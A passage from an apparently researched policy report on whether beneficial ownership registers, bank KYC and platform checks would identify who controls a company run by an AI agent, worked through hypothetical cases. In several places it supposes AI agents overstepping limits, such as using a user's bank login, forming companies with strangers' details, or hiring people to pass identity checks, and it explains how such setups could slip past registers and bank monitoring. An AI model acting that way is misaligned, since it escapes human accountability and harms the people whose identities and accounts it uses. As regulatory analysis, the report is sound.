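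If Harbour Goods LLC had money in the bank, the landlord would probably take the other side and want the judge to accept that it was a real company that could owe him rent. If he proved that it did not legally exist, he could again pursue only the worker for the rent.

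## What would a beneficial ownership register show for a company run by an AI?

The register would show a human's name or no name, because the usual definitions of a beneficial owner cover only humans. In the United States, the federal register would have no current entry for a domestic company, since the Treasury no longer collects the information. British and European registers would usually give a name, but the entry would not show that an AI made the decisions.

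If Harbour Goods is a real company, the landlord can sue it without knowing who owns it. But a police officer who suspects the boxes contain stolen goods needs a person to question, and beneficial ownership registers exist to identify one.

### The international definition

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards against money laundering. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. The definition also covers anyone with "ultimate effective control" over a company. A company can have several beneficial owners, but they must all be human.

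"Ultimately" means that an investigator has to look past companies and nominees. If another company holds the shares in Harbour Goods, she asks who owns that company, and continues until she reaches people.

She begins with ownership. Countries may set a minimum shareholding, which FATF caps at 25 per cent. In Case A, this test identifies the firm's main owners, if anyone holds enough shares. In Case B, it identifies the founder, because he still owns all the shares. He hasn't read a message from his AI agent for months, but that doesn't affect the result.

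A search for a beneficial owner can also find no one for ordinary reasons. If the threshold is 20 per cent and six people hold equal shares, each has under 17 per cent and none qualifies. If two companies own each other, as in Bayern's structure, the chain of owners leads back to where it started without reaching a human.

If ownership doesn't show who is really in charge, or leaves doubt about it, the investigator looks for control by other means. FATF's examples include special voting rights, the power to appoint most of the senior management, the terms of a loan, and informal influence over relatives or associates. A person who makes the strategic decisions may also qualify.

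The AI manager at Harbour Goods takes those decisions, but it isn't a natural person, so the investigator has to find out who controls the AI. In Case B the founder could replace it at any time. In Case C the only candidate may be the company that supplies the model, because it could cut off access. FATF considers that a bank will rarely control a borrower just by lending it money, and the same reasoning would probably exclude a supplier that only rents out a model.

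When nobody qualifies under either test, FATF's fallback is the company's senior managing official, the human in the top management post, who should be "recorded as holding this position". This does not make the manager a beneficial owner, and a carefully kept register would show the difference clearly.

For a company run by an AI, this entry could be quite misleading, because the official listed might be a nominee director who signs whatever the software produces. If no human holds a senior post, as may be possible in an American LLC, there is nobody to list under FATF's fallback.

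FATF also expects the record to show how a person owns or controls the company, for example by holding 60 per cent of the votes, but not who or what makes the daily decisions. The entry for the firm in Case A could therefore be complete and correct without mentioning the AI agent that hires its staff.

### The United States after August 2026

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create a national database of beneficial owners. FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, would run it for law enforcement and other authorised bodies, so neither the worker nor the landlord could have searched it. State records were a poor substitute because very few states asked companies for this information, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

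The reporting duty began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to the lawyers Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. After several court injunctions, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies on an interim basis in March 2025, leaving about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the duty.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent. Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report their foreign beneficial owners, but not their American ones.

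FinCEN will also delete the data it already holds on Americans. It plans to search the database once for people it reasonably believes to be US persons, for instance because they gave a US passport number. Bisanz and colleagues note that the deletion will not cover filings made after 10 February 2027. FinCEN will post a notice when it has finished but won't confirm whether it has deleted a particular person's data, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*.

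Suppose Harbour Goods LLC is a Delaware company and the founder in Case B is American. If he formed it in 2024 and filed a report, an officer with access to the database might still find his name today, but probably not next spring. If he formed it in 2026, there would be no report. The Delaware file would list the address of a registered agent, who may never have met the founder.

If the founder had instead formed the company in Canada and registered it in Delaware, its report would contain its name, its American business address and a tax number. The present rule would let the company leave out his name because he is American, but would require it to name a Canadian founder.

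FinCEN's *Final Rule* (2026) defends this partly by noting that banks must still collect beneficial ownership information from companies that open accounts, and that law enforcement can request it. This would work reasonably well in Case A, where an officer could trace the worker's wages to the firm's bank. It helps less when she has a company's name but no payment to trace, because she would first have to find out which bank to ask. What banks must collect may also change, because FinCEN has to revise their duty to fit the narrower reporting rule.

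The exemption may not last, because 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn it and to stop the deletion. They argue that FinCEN rewrote a law that Congress meant to cover most companies, and that destroying the data would break federal record-keeping rules. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share of businesses now exempt at 99.9 per cent, which matches the fall in covered companies from 32 million to about 20,000.

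The states seem to have a serious argument, since an exemption this large leaves little of the original system. But the exemption remains in force while the case continues, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If it has, a victory for the states could restore the duty to report but not the deleted data.

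Two other legal developments matter less than they might seem to:

- The Supreme Court declined on 5 October to hear two challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. The Act therefore stands, but almost no company has to report under it.
- GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, finds that FinCEN had no valid ground for skipping the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. Those 60 days ended in October anyway.

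The original American system had an unusually broad test of control. It covered senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, important decision-makers, and people with any other form of substantial control (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN deliberately left that last category open. Open Ownership's *Coverage of corporate vehicles in beneficial ownership disclosure regimes* quotes FinCEN's explanation that control exercised "in novel and less conventional ways can still be substantial", with decentralised autonomous organisations as one example.

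The founder in Case B would have had to report under that test, both as the owner and as the person who could replace the management. For a company with no human in charge, the test would have identified no one, although FinCEN wrote that it "expects that every reporting company will be substantially controlled" by at least one individual. An AI running such a company would have had to leave the form blank or name someone who didn't meet the test.

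### The United Kingdom's public register

Since 2016, British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control". The main conditions are:

- holding more than 25 per cent of the shares
- holding more than 25 per cent of the votes
- having the right to appoint or remove most of the board
- having the right to exercise, or actually exercising, significant influence or control over the company

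Further rules cover people who control a company through a trust or partnership. The last condition in the list fits Case B well, because a person who has the right to control the company qualifies even if he never uses that right. Agency law similarly treats a person who could give orders but does not as a principal.

Anyone can search the register online for free. A reader who looked up Harbour Goods Ltd would see the founder's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and the kind of control he has. His home address would normally stay private. In Case A she might see another company's name instead and need to look that company up too, because the register can list a corporate owner that must disclose its own controllers.

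A British company can also report that it has no registrable person, as a business with six equal shareholders may properly do. Britain doesn't use FATF's fallback of naming a senior manager in this register, but the same website lists the company's directors, at least one of whom must be human, so a reader would normally still find a person's name.

For most of the register's history, nobody had to prove that the people on it existed. Since 18 November 2025, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has required new directors to verify their identity before they take up the post, and new people with significant control to do so soon after a company reports them. Existing directors and people with significant control had to follow in stages over the next year. They can verify online, usually by matching their face to a passport or similar document, or through a professional authorised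 by Companies House, the registrar.

Identity verification makes the register less likely to list an invented owner, but it establishes only that the founder is who he says he is. It can't show whether he runs Harbour Goods, follows someone else's orders, or is no longer involved with the company.

In Case C, an AI agent couldn't properly become a director or a registered controller itself. A human would have to verify her identity instead, and her name would then appear on the register. If the AI manager had asked the worker to become a director, just as it asked her to rent the storage unit, an investigator might find her listed as a director of the company she thought she was working for. The listing would be correct, but it wouldn't identify who had set up the business.

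### The European Union's registers

Every EU member state has to keep a register of beneficial owners. The rules are in the middle of a change, because in 2024 the EU adopted a new anti-money-laundering package whose parts start at different times:

| Part of the package | Date |
|---|---|
| A new EU authority against money laundering, based in Frankfurt, begins work | 1 July 2025 |
| Deadline for national rules on who may consult the registers | 10 July 2026 |
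| A directly binding regulation, with a common definition of beneficial owner, applies | 10 July 2027 |
| Deadline for most of the remaining national rules | 10 July 2027 |

Until July 2027, the older directive's definition still applies, and a senior manager can count as a beneficial owner if the company has tried every other way to identify one and there are no grounds for suspicion. The new rules distinguish more clearly between senior managers and beneficial owners. A company that finds no beneficial owner will have to tell the register so, justify that conclusion, and provide its senior managers' details.

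In 2026, an investigator looking up Harbour Goods, a company run by an AI, might see a director's name under "beneficial owner" and assume that he controlled it. From 2027, she should see that the company could not identify an owner, and why. A company with no human in control would have to explain why it could not name an owner, or lie, and she could check whichever claim it made.

The new regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent or more and includes rights to a share of the company's profits. It also tests for control separately. The founder in Case B would appear in the register under both the old and new definitions.

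### Who may look at the European registers?

The EU has changed the rules on who can see beneficial ownership registers several times. A 2015 directive limited access to the authorities, businesses such as banks, and people with a "legitimate interest". In 2018 the EU opened the company registers to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in the *Luxembourg Business Registers* case because it interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection.

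The court approved the narrower kind of access in May 2026, after several Italian trust companies objected to reporting the beneficial owners behind trust mandates, which are contracts under which a trust company manages a client's property. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Anti-money laundering* (2026), the judgment held that public access was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights if the person asking had a legitimate interest.

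Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the two rulings are consistent. The 2022 case concerned access by a potentially unlimited number of people, whereas the rules in the 2026 case limited access to people who could show an interest in preventing money laundering, terrorist financing or related crimes, and let owners at serious risk ask for an exemption. The court added that a judge must be able to protect an owner's data while the owner challenges a refused exemption. The 2026 case was about trust-like arrangements rather than companies, but its reasoning supports the similar access rules for companies.

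Police and financial investigators don't need to show a legitimate interest. Under the 2024 package, journalists and civil society groups that work on money laundering have one, and so do people who are likely to enter into a transaction with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. The worker might qualify before she accepts a job from Harbour Goods if she has that concern, but she would need to know that the right exists. The landlord couldn't request information about Harbour Goods because he has never heard of it.

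Andres Knobel, the lead beneficial ownership researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, thinks access by legitimate interest does not work. He cites a 2025 finding by Transparency International that it was not functioning properly in most EU countries. He also describes how Argentina's commercial registry introduced a legitimate interest test for shareholder data while a former vice president was under investigation for corruption. The registry decided that the journalists and legislators investigating the case had no legitimate interest, and they had to go to court.

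Those examples are good evidence of how a registry can misuse the test, although the 2025 finding predates the July 2026 deadline for the new access rules. Presuming that journalists have an interest should remove one excuse for refusing them, but it won't help much if registries are slow or lack staff.

### A separate ruling on shareholders

Another judgment, on 3 September 2026, concerned lists of shareholders rather than registers of beneficial owners. Latvian law let anyone download the names, dates of birth or identity numbers, and contact details of every shareholder in a public limited company. Seventeen minority shareholders of one company objected. According to *EU law does not require the disclosure of information* (IDPC, 2026), a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the court held that EU law does not require this disclosure and does not allow it online without conditions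 such as a legitimate interest.

The ruling makes beneficial ownership registers harder to check, though it doesn't change who counts as a beneficial owner or who may consult the registers. Knobel points out that outsiders can't confirm who is at the top of a chain of companies unless they know who owns each layer. He notes that a company's founding documents, which name its first shareholders, remain public. A journalist could still learn who started Harbour Goods, but perhaps not who bought it a year later.

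### What would the officer read about Harbour Goods?

The table assumes that Harbour Goods trades through a company formed in the place shown. In Case A its main owners are people with large shareholdings. In Case B the founder owns all of it.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No current entry; perhaps an old one awaiting deletion | The same | No current entry |
| United Kingdom | The main owners | The founder | A person with no real control, or a statement that nobody qualifies; also a director |
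| European Union | The main owners | The founder | A person with no real control, or a senior manager |

In Case A, the British and European entries would be accurate. If the officer asked, the owners could tell her that an AI agent directs the staff.

The register would also correctly list the founder in Case B. Even if he knows nothing about the storage unit, the entry would lead the officer to someone who can open the accounts, retrieve the AI agent's records and switch the agent off.

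The entries for Case C are more speculative, because nobody has confirmed that such a company exists. If software had formed it with a stranger's details, the officer would visit someone who knew nothing about it. If no human had any role in it, the British or European record would lack information the law requires, and the registrar might notice the gap. If Harbour Goods were only a payment account and a client profile, with no company behind them, the officer would find nothing in any country's register.

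ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), also by Knobel, suggests that "humanless companies" may already exist without anyone checking, but gives no example. Few of the more than 140 jurisdictions the Tax Justice Network monitors have public registers, though, so a lack of known examples isn't strong evidence that there are none.

### Knobel's four situations

In a May 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network, Knobel considered who the beneficial owner would be when AI helps to set up or run a company. He described four situations:

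| Who registers the company? | Who controls it? | What is new about it? |
|---|---|---|
| A human, using a false identity made by AI | The human | Little; it resembles the use of a nominee |
| AI automates the registration | The human | Little; it resembles forming shelf companies in bulk |
| A human or a company | AI | A human founder may have no influence over decisions |
| AI | AI | There may be no human founder or owner |

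The third situation roughly corresponds to Case B, though Knobel's description would also cover a founder who has permanently given up the power to intervene. The fourth corresponds to Case C. Case A doesn't appear as a separate situation. Its firm has registered honestly and remains in control, so the usual definition covers the right people.

Knobel thinks a company can have a beneficial owner even when there are no humans in its chain of ownership. In his example, John sets up two companies that own each other. John still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions, so he is the beneficial owner through control.

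This works against a human who hides behind circular ownership, but not if John has handed those tasks to software and can't take them back, as in Bayern's version. The ownership and control tests then both fail, and the fallback gives at most a manager's name.

Knobel also distinguishes AI from simpler automation. If a program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, the person who set those rules could still be the beneficial owner, much as someone who creates a trust can decide in advance how it will work. An AI that acts with "substantial autonomy" is different, in his view, because even its developers can't always predict or control what it does. He argues that a founder who only paid for such a service, particularly a founder with no technical background, could not reasonably count as a beneficial owner on the basis of control.

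That seems too generous to the founder. He may not be able to predict which supplier the AI will choose, but he can still cancel its subscription, empty its account or appoint a human manager. Under the British test, the right to exercise control would be enough to put him on the register.

The disagreement has little practical effect in Case B because the founder owns the company, so the ownership test identifies him anyway. Knobel accepts that the law might take this "shortcut". His argument matters more when a founder has neither shares nor power to intervene, or when someone asks an AI to make money and it forms a company which that person never owned.

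### Should anyone who benefits count as an owner?

Knobel would treat any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner, because he expects humans to go on using AI for their own gain. The idea predates the problem of AI-controlled companies. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary* (2022) proposed adding to FATF's definition anyone who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from a company. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends.

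Open Ownership, which advises governments on these registers, also recommends that definitions cover people who benefit from a company or enjoy its assets. Under FATF's narrower standard, benefiting from a company does not by itself make someone a beneficial owner, but a person's use of its assets may be a reason to investigate whether they control it.

The difference matters if Harbour Goods sends its profits to someone who has no shares in it. Suppose the company makes a $4,000 profit in a month, and the AI agent transfers it to the user who once asked it to earn some money. Knobel's test would make that user a beneficial owner even if he did not know that the company existed, while neither of the usual tests would necessarily identify him. Once he was identified, an investigator could ask him what he had told the AI to do and which service he used.

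If the AI agent leaves the $4,000 in the company's account, nobody has received it, but the words "may obtain" could cover someone who is able to take it. In Case B, the founder can pay himself a dividend whenever he likes, though he is already on the register as the owner. In Case C, if the account is in the user's name, the user could log in and withdraw the money, so it would be reasonable to count him too.

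But if the money belongs to a company with no human member and no human can access it, there is no one to count as a beneficial owner. The same is true if the AI agent spends the $4,000 on more stock, because Harbour Goods becomes more valuable each month but no particular person gains.

A workable definition of "benefit" would have to exclude people who only receive a fair price for what they supply. Otherwise, the worker might be a beneficial owner of Harbour Goods because of her wages, the landlord because of his rent, and the AI vendor because of its fees, which would be absurd. With that exclusion, a company that reinvested all its profits could again have no beneficial owner.

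The test also depends on when the money moves. An AI agent might keep all the money for three years and then make a large payment to someone. The register could be blank until then, so an officer who checked it during those years, after rent payments stopped, would not be able to identify the future recipient.

Applying the test would require registers to collect much more information than they usually do. Knobel suggests that they may have to record a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. This would make the registers more useful to police and tax offices, but more intrusive. European judges already object to unrestricted access to names and shareholdings, so they would surely object to the same access to bank details.

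Knobel also hopes that a benefit-based definition would leave at least one human liable for the harm an AI-run company causes. Such liability is easier to justify for a user who spends the profits than for a stranger who finds an unexpected $50 in his account. The law could limit each person's liability to what he received. Someone who received nothing because the AI agent kept the money would then owe nothing, but the landlord and the worker could still try to claim what was in the company's account.

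The definition is therefore less useful when software accumulates the profits than when they leave the company. Knobel's other remedy, described in ACAMS Today, does not depend on where the money goes. It would require every company to involve at least one human with a verified identity, who would accept liability if nobody else is responsible. Officials would check this when the company was formed. They would check again whenever its ownership changed, because an AI agent could otherwise take over a company that a human had registered.

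## What do identity checks by banks, payment firms and work platforms ask?

A bank that opens a business account has to find out who the customer is, who owns and runs it, and what the account is for. It doesn't have to check whether the person running the business has left the work to software. Payment firms make similar checks on the people they pay. Work platforms usually know much more about their workers than about the clients who hire them.

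The bank's file matters most in the United States, where the federal register no longer covers domestic companies.

### Opening an account

Suppose the founder in Case B formed Harbour Goods LLC at the start of 2025 and went straight to an American bank. The bank had to take four steps:

1. It identified the customer, which was the company and not the founder. It took the company's name, address and tax number, and confirmed that the company existed, usually from its formation papers.
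2. It identified anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company, and one person with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. Only humans count for either purpose.
3. It asked what the company did and how it would use the account, so that it could judge later what was normal.
4. It monitored the account from then on.

The bank does not have to verify everything on this list. It must check the founder's identity, typically from a passport or driving licence. But it may accept his statement that he owns and runs Harbour Goods, unless it knows something that casts doubt on it.

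A week later, the founder gives his AI agent the login and a payment card. The bank's file is still accurate, because it records who opened the account and who owns the company, not who or what operates the account each day. American rules require a bank to look into people with authority over a company's account, such as signatories, only when it can't confirm the company's identity in the usual ways. Many banks ask about signatories anyway, but a program that logs in with the founder's password isn't a signatory.

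Banks have always had this gap in their knowledge. They rarely know whether a director enters the payments himself or leaves them to a bookkeeper, and they seldom need to, because the company is responsible for the bookkeeper's actions. The same reasoning applies to the firm in Case A, and to Case B if a court treats the software as the founder's instrument.

A company with no human in control should have trouble at the second step. If two LLCs own each other and are run only by software, as in Bayern's structure, neither can truthfully name a person in control, and a bank that followed the rules would turn them away. Banks may therefore be a bigger obstacle to such companies than the offices that register them. But banks check most closely when an account is opened, and a founder who runs the company then may give up control a year later.

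### The order of 13 February 2026

Until February 2026, an American bank had to repeat the second step whenever the company opened another account. As the law firm Mintz (2026) explains, it made no difference how recently the bank had verified the same people. FinCEN then issued an order, FIN-2026-R001, that took effect at once. According to FinCEN, a bank now has to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners only:

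- when the company first opens an account with it
- when it knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question
- when its own risk-based procedures for ongoing checks require it

The order applies to banks, broker-dealers, mutual funds and some futures firms, which are the firms under the original rule according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions*. Credit unions may also use it, according to *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), a notice from their regulator, NCUA. Limiting checks is optional, since under the passage quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Beneficial Owner Relief*, institutions "may instead limit" them. A cautious bank can keep asking every time. All these institutions must still monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions.

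FinCEN thought the change was unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that represents small businesses. That seems right for Case A, where a second form would only repeat the first. Even in Case B, a second form would give the same founder's name.

The old rule had the useful side effect that someone had to confirm again who was in charge each time a company opened a new account. If the AI agent at Harbour Goods now applies for a second account at the same bank, the bank can rely on what the founder told it in 2025, even if he has since sold the company or given up his power over it. The exception for doubtful information helps only if the bank hears about the change, and a founder who no longer reads his messages is unlikely to report it. As a result, the bank files that FinCEN relied on when it ended the reporting duty for domestic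 companies can be older than they used to be.

### What might monitoring notice?

Banks compare a customer's payments with what they expect from that kind of customer. They must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN. The Harbour Goods account receives income from sales and pays suppliers, a freelancer every Friday and a small storage deposit, none of which would look suspicious to a compliance officer.

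The bank might see signs of automation, such as payments at three in the morning or logins from a data centre, but these aren't suspicious in themselves. Ordinary payroll software also pays people overnight on a fixed schedule, and the bank is looking for signs of crime or for payments with no apparent lawful purpose. A lawful business run by an AI may not stand out, because its finances are like those of other businesses.

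A change in the pattern is more likely to attract attention. If the AI agent stopped selling household goods and began to pay 300 strangers for small errands, the account would no longer match the purpose the founder had given, and the bank might call him. If he couldn't say who the worker is or what the storage unit is for, he would sound very much like a nominee, and the bank might report him or close the account. Monitoring could therefore expose Case B, though the bank would probably suspect that a human was hiding behind the founder. The worker and the landlord wouldn't hear about a report, because banks have to keep them confidential.

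The US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may also weigh how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Weighing the length of the relationship would make sense for a bakery that has used the same branch for 20 years, but it would work badly in Case B, where the account looks more trustworthy with each year of the founder's absence.

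### The European rules from 2027

The EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 requires much the same steps, but it also makes banks update their information on every customer at least once every five years, and every year for higher-risk customers. American law sets no fixed interval. If the founder of a European version of Harbour Goods gave up control soon after opening the account, the bank should discover it within five years, as long as someone answers its questions truthfully.

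European banks must also identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and check their authority to do so, a duty that already exists and that the new regulation keeps. This comes closer than the American rules to covering whoever operates the account, but an AI agent isn't a person, so a bank would probably treat an instruction sent through the founder's login as the founder's own. If the AI manager sent the worker to the branch to sign a document for the company, the bank would have to identify the worker but would have no equivalent duty to find out about the manager.

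### Stablecoins and self-held wallets

Harbour Goods might pay the worker in stablecoins, without using a bank account. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. People hold these tokens in wallets, which are essentially secret keys for spending them. An exchange that keeps a customer's keys normally has to identify that customer. In a self-held wallet, the user or the user's software keeps the keys, and no firm opens an account or asks for a passport.

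The GENIUS Act, the US federal law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027. One of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has finished its rules on matters such as reserves and redemption. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate set of rules, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Those rules still seem to be only proposals:

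- In June 2026, five federal agencies proposed that certain issuers should have to run a customer identification programme, as PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports.
- The OCC proposed the same month that issuers should have to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Applying Bank Secrecy Act to Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).
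- In August, the Treasury proposed to extend liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, as reported by Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*.

The June identification proposal covers only people who deal directly with the issuer. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check customers because they considered it unfeasible. That is reasonable, because an issuer can't identify everyone who receives its tokens. But the issuer would then know who first bought the tokens and who redeemed them, and might not know who held them in between.

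Suppose the AI manager pays the worker $200 in stablecoins from a self-held wallet. When she sells them through an exchange, the exchange checks her identity but sees the manager's wallet only as a string of characters. An investigator can still trace the payment back, because most stablecoins move on public blockchains. If the tokens originally came from an exchange, that exchange should have a customer's name, which in Case B might be the founder's.

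Regulators know about this gap. In 2026, FATF approved two reports on the risks of stablecoins and self-held wallets. According to Particle News, FATF says stablecoins made up 84 per cent of illicit transaction volume in 2025. That figure seems to cover only virtual assets, and it doesn't show what share of stablecoin payments is illicit. In a separate 2026 report on decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchain programs), FATF advises against dealing with any such arrangement where its standards, including customer checks, can't be met.

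American and European rules on identity checks for transfers are diverging. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to include cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In the EU, a crypto firm already has to check whether its customer controls a self-held wallet when the customer moves more than €1,000 to or from it. This check establishes only who controls the wallet, so a founder whose AI agent uses his wallet would pass it without lying.

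### Whom do work platforms have to check?

The laws that make platforms collect identities mostly concern the people who receive money. Payment firms have to know whom they are paying. Stripe, a payment company that many platforms use, says in its guide *Upcoming requirements updates* that financial regulators enforce know-your-customer (KYC) requirements on it. Platforms can have a payment firm do the checks for them. For example, Handshake AI, which pays people for online work, uses Stripe to verify their identities, according to Handshake's *How to Set Up Stripe*.

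Tax law has the same focus. EU platforms must collect the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who earn money through them, and American platforms need a worker's tax number once they have paid her more than a set amount. Consumer law adds checks on sellers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to identify the traders who use them, and the American INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to identify people who sell large quantities of new goods.

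All these laws treat the client who hires a freelancer like a shopper. No general American or EU law seems to require a work platform to verify who that client is. Sanctions are an exception, because a platform may not deal with a sanctioned person, whether client or worker. Even there, the worker may notice the checks first. The Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman for JURIST learned during registration that paid tasks were not available in his country. He argues that compliance software often blocks more people than sanctions law requires.

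Platforms have less reason to worry about clients, because a client usually pays by card and the bank that issued the card has already identified its holder. Upwork shows workers whether a client's payment method is verified. Verification would give the worker at Harbour Goods some assurance of being paid, but she still wouldn't know who or what was writing the messages.

### How does RentAHuman check clients and pay workers?

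RentAHuman lets an AI agent open its own client account with a name and an email address. The company's setup instructions, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, describe this as self-registration with "no Google OAuth or human operator needed". The other option is to link the AI agent to a human operator, who enters a code on the website.

Each installation also gets a cryptographic identity, a pair of keys that makes it hard for anyone else to pose as that account. The keys can show a worker that the same client messaged her yesterday and today, but not who the client is. One user can create several of these identities and switch between them. The instructions mention a "verified" status, which an account needs before it can create additional access keys, but don't explain what someone has to prove to get it.

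Identity checks on workers are more visible than those on clients. In February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar found that worker profiles could carry identity-verification badges, while clients had only the unreliable label showing the poster's type. They recommend requiring that the poster's type be disclosed accurately.

Reports differ on how payments are made, partly because the site seems to have changed. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, written soon after the launch, reported that workers received stablecoins. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* listed cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits. Mehta and Deshkumar's data suggest that prices were never usually set in cryptocurrency, because 290 of the 303 posts used dollars or euros and only the other 13 used a cryptocurrency.

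The company's own instructions are the best evidence for the client's side. A standard client pays in advance through Stripe's checkout page, and the money stays in escrow until the job is finished or the time for objecting runs out. A dissatisfied client can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the dispute. Enterprise clients pay only after confirming that the work is complete. API Evangelist's July 2026 profile, *Rentahuman*, adds that clients can fund escrow by card or with the stablecoin USDC.

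The evidence on the worker's side is weaker. The lawyer writing for JURIST looked at the payment page and found ordinary card and bank-transfer systems. TopAIHubs' *What is RentAHuman.ai*, a directory entry, describes workers setting up accounts with Stripe Connect, Stripe's service for paying a platform's users. But client software can still see workers' cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Most payments probably now go through Stripe, with stablecoins as an alternative for at least some clients.

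A worker on RentAHuman may have to satisfy Stripe's identity checks before a client that gave only a name and an email address can pay her. If the client paid by card, the officer can trace the card. If the client used USDC from a self-held wallet, the officer may have only the wallet and an email address. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, lists its team size as three on its page *RentAHuman*, which leaves few people to examine doubtful clients.

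Two similar services require no more. On Human Pages, an AI agent can begin hiring as soon as it registers. Verification is optional, according to instructions reproduced on Socket, a site that catalogues software packages, and it earns only a "trust badge" without affecting how many people the agent can hire. *Human Pages* lists a tool for checking whether a worker has proved that she is human. A client can prove that it controls a web domain, which would be useful in Case A if the domain belonged to a known firm. Product Hunt's *RequestHuman* describes a marketplace where AI agents can post paid tasks without signing up, though it has six followers on that site and may have had hardly any users.

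### Have regulators addressed accounts run by AI agents?

Regulators have written about AI mainly as a tool for criminals. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* warns that criminals can use fake images and voices to defeat identity checks. Its 2026 update on virtual assets mentions that autonomous AI agents could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in blockchain software, according to a summary by the compliance company 21 Analytics. According to headlines published by AMLP Forum, British financial authorities have jointly warned that advanced AI models are intensifying fraud and cyber threats, and a US executive order called "Restoring Integrity" tightens banks' due diligence and identity checks.

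None of these seems to cover a customer who passes every check honestly and then lets an AI agent operate the account. FinCEN's announcement of the February order doesn't mention AI. Better deepfake detection would stop an applicant who didn't exist, but it wouldn't affect Case A or Case B, because the face on the screen belongs to the right person. A bank would learn about the AI agent only if it asked a new question or if the agent had its own credential that the bank could recognise.

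### What would the files show?

The table assumes that Harbour Goods hired the worker through a platform with checks like RentAHuman's.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's file | The firm, its main owners and a manager | The company, with the founder as owner and person in control | An account holder who may know nothing about the business |
| Bank's monitoring | Ordinary business payments | The same, unless the bank asks the founder about one | Possibly payments that don't fit the account holder |
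| Platform's file on the client | A name, an email address and the firm's card | A name, an email address and the founder's card | A name, an email address, and someone's card or a wallet |

In Case A, the files identify everyone legally responsible. The firm could also tell its bank that an AI agent makes some of its payments, but the standard questions don't prompt it to.

In Case B the officer reaches the founder through either the bank or the card he left with the AI agent. The bank's record of the account's purpose might be particularly useful to her. If the founder wrote "online sale of household goods", he would struggle to argue later that renting space for stock had nothing to do with his business.

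Case C depends on whose account the AI agent used. If it used the login of a user who had asked it to tidy his inbox, the bank's file would describe him accurately but still mislead the officer about Harbour Goods. The user might notice strange payments on his statement and call the bank, which is probably the quickest way for such a business to be discovered.

The software could also hire someone to be the account holder. One RentAHuman post in Mehta and Deshkumar's study offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Five other posts, all from programmatic channels, offered people mostly $3 to $5 to register with cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services and complete the identity checks. The study classes all six posts as fraud and doesn't establish whether a human or an AI was behind them. A bank that checked someone hired this way would find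 a real person with a genuine passport, and would have only that person's name on file.

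## How often do registers and identity checks catch hidden controllers?

Nearly all the evidence concerns humans who hide behind other humans, and it suggests that registers and identity checks miss many of them. Nobody knows the exact rate, because investigators can count only the hidden controllers they have found. Researchers have instead tested whether firms ask customers for identification, while officials and journalists have looked for false or missing register entries.

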